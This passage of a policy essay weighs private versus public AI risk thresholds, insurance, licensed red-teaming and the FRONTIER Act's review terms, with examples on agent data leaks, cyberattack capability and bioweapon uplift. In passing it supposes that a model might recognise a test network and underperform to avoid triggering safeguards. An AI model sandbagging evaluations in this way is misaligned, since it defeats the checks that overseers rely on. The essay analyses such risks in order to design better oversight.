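Compulsory insurance would stop developers from choosing who judges them, but it would work only if insurers were stricter than cyber insurers have been.

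Insurers also gain little from preventing harm that their customers don't have to pay for, and Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* points out that a victim has to prove that the developer skipped a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. To make insurers strict, a legislature would therefore have to make developers liable for more. Ball would make them liable for less, so the two proposals would be difficult to combine.

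### Data leaks by a customer-service agent

The argument for private thresholds is strongest when losses are frequent and easy to count. Suppose an insurer covers 500 businesses, each with an AI agent that answers customers. Each agent has 1 million conversations a year and reveals another customer's details in one of every 100,000. The insurer would see 10 leaks per business and 5,000 in total each year.

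Within a year, the insurer can compare the agents that passed its evaluation easily with those that only just passed. If both groups leak equally often, the test is probably measuring the wrong thing. If leaks cost more than expected, the insurer can tighten the cut-off at the next renewal. Privacy law still applies whatever the insurer decides.

The weak point is that a business may never notice a leak. Businesses that look harder will report more leaks, so the most careful customers could appear to be the worst. The insurer could plant fake customer records in each system and have testers try to extract them, which would give it a measure that doesn't depend on what the business chooses to report.

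Fathom makes much the same distinction in a Washington Examiner article, favouring voluntary checks for everyday problems, such as unreliable business agents, and compulsory checks for catastrophic risks.

### Cyberattack capability

Cyberattacks are common, but the victim often can't tell whether the attacker used AI, let alone which model. Many victims also have no contract with the developer. Developers and their insurers therefore learn less from these losses than from data leaks, and have less reason to act on them.

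Private thresholds have still been useful here. OpenAI began tightening its controls on Astra in August 2026 because of its own Critical threshold, nearly four months before AISI published its results. No public threshold would have made the company do so. But OpenAI also decided when the safeguards were good enough to release the model, and it had the most to gain from the release.

It would be reasonable to let a developer's threshold trigger precautions but not settle whether a model is safe to release. A tester the developer did not choose could check the result, and a government that knows what attackers are doing could set the cut-off for release. The NSA's classified threshold determines only which models officials may see early, not which are safe to release.

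### Help with biological weapons

With biological weapons, a private body can't learn from its losses. Suppose a company's threshold allows a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model helps someone to carry out an attack with mass casualties. The chance of 20 years without such an attack is:

(1 − 0.0001)²⁰ = 99.8%.

If the company has misjudged and the real risk is 1 in 1,000 a year, the chance of no attack in 20 years is still 98%. Two decades of experience would therefore barely distinguish the intended threshold from one ten times too lax. The promise to replace a bad threshold later offers little protection, because the first clear evidence that it was bad might be an attack.

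Commercial insurance can't fill the gap either, since the possible losses are far larger than any insurer could pay. Trout (2024) proposed in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that the government insure such risks and charge developers according to the danger they create. Participation would be compulsory above a certain level of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for the efficiency of the methods. But officials would have to estimate the risk from each developer to set the charges, and a government able to do that could probably set the threshold as well.

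In Hadfield and Clark's own example, private companies test models but don't choose the acceptable risk. A government would announce a date by which every frontier developer must hire a licensed red-teaming company to attack its models and find their weaknesses. A public group of experts would license companies whose methods justify "high confidence" that a model won't help non-state groups make listed toxins. The experts would decide what "high confidence" requires and could add specific measures as knowledge improved.

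To make the risk estimates themselves harder to manipulate, Koessler and colleagues suggest that separate assessors each judge how much a model helps with one stage of an attack, from the initial idea to acquiring, producing, preparing and releasing the weapon. An assessor who sees only one stage can't easily adjust the overall estimate to suit the company.

Until a government sets up something like this, developers' thresholds are better than nothing for triggering protections. But they are a poor basis for telling the public that a model below the threshold is safe, because no one has the experience to support that claim.

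### Terms that keep a threshold interim

A private body can make its threshold easier to replace by agreeing the terms of its replacement at the start, before anyone has built a business around the number. Six terms would help:

- The body publishes its reasoning, including the harm it considered and why it didn't choose a higher or lower number. A regulator can then correct the threshold without repeating all the work.
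- The people who write the threshold don't test models against it or sell anything that depends on the result. They still need data from testers and insurers, or they will not learn which rules fail.
- The threshold has an expiry date, ideally within a year or two, given how quickly models have overtaken tests.
- Certain events force an earlier review, such as a serious incident or a sharp fall in the cost of an attack.
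- The terms state what happens if the threshold expires without a replacement. If it simply lapsed, companies that disliked it would gain by delaying the review. If it stayed in force, nobody would have to finish the review. A stricter default gives companies a reason to finish on time.
- A public authority can change or suspend the threshold without the private body's consent.

The FRONTIER Act contains similar terms. Officials would review the requirements for safety frameworks every year. A licensed verifier would report on each of the largest developers at least every six months. If an earlier favourable finding no longer held, the verifier would have seven days to report this. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

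However, the standard behind these deadlines is loose. The bill treats a developer's precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, a verifier could accept a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an average loss of $10 billion, for any model expected to bring more than $10 billion in benefits. The benefits and the risk might also fall on different people.

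### An example clause

A standards panel that wanted to limit cyberattack capability might write:

> A developer must apply the safeguards in Annex A before releasing a model that takes over the test network in any of twenty 24-hour attempts. The Panel publishes its reasons for this threshold. Its members may not test models or sell services to developers. The Panel must review the threshold within 30 days if a model takes over the network for less than $50, or if a released model contributes to a serious break-in. The threshold expires on 31 December 2027. If the Panel has not replaced it by then, Annex A applies to every model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The national AI regulator may change or suspend this clause at any time.

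The clause could fail even though it includes all six terms. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of ten has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of failing all 20 attempts and so not triggering the safeguards, but a criminal could keep trying. The model might also recognise the test network and underperform, and the clause requires no check for this. A developer could apply every safeguard in Annex A without showing that any of them works, and many companies passed cyber insurers' questionnaires this way.

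The words "before releasing" leave out models that a developer uses only internally, as OpenAI's were when they broke into Hugging Face. The review after a serious break-in depends on someone tracing the attack to a particular model, and the developer may be the only one who can.

The Panel could also easily get around the expiry date. On 30 December 2027 it could replace the threshold with an identical one that expires two years later, and do the same again in 2029. Requiring the regulator to approve any second renewal would make this harder.

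That rule, like the power to override the Panel, depends on how capable the regulator is. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on LessWrong, raises this problem with the federal bill, which would give the government strong powers, including the power to suspend a model. A regulator with too few experts to check the Panel's evidence would probably approve whatever the Panel sent it.
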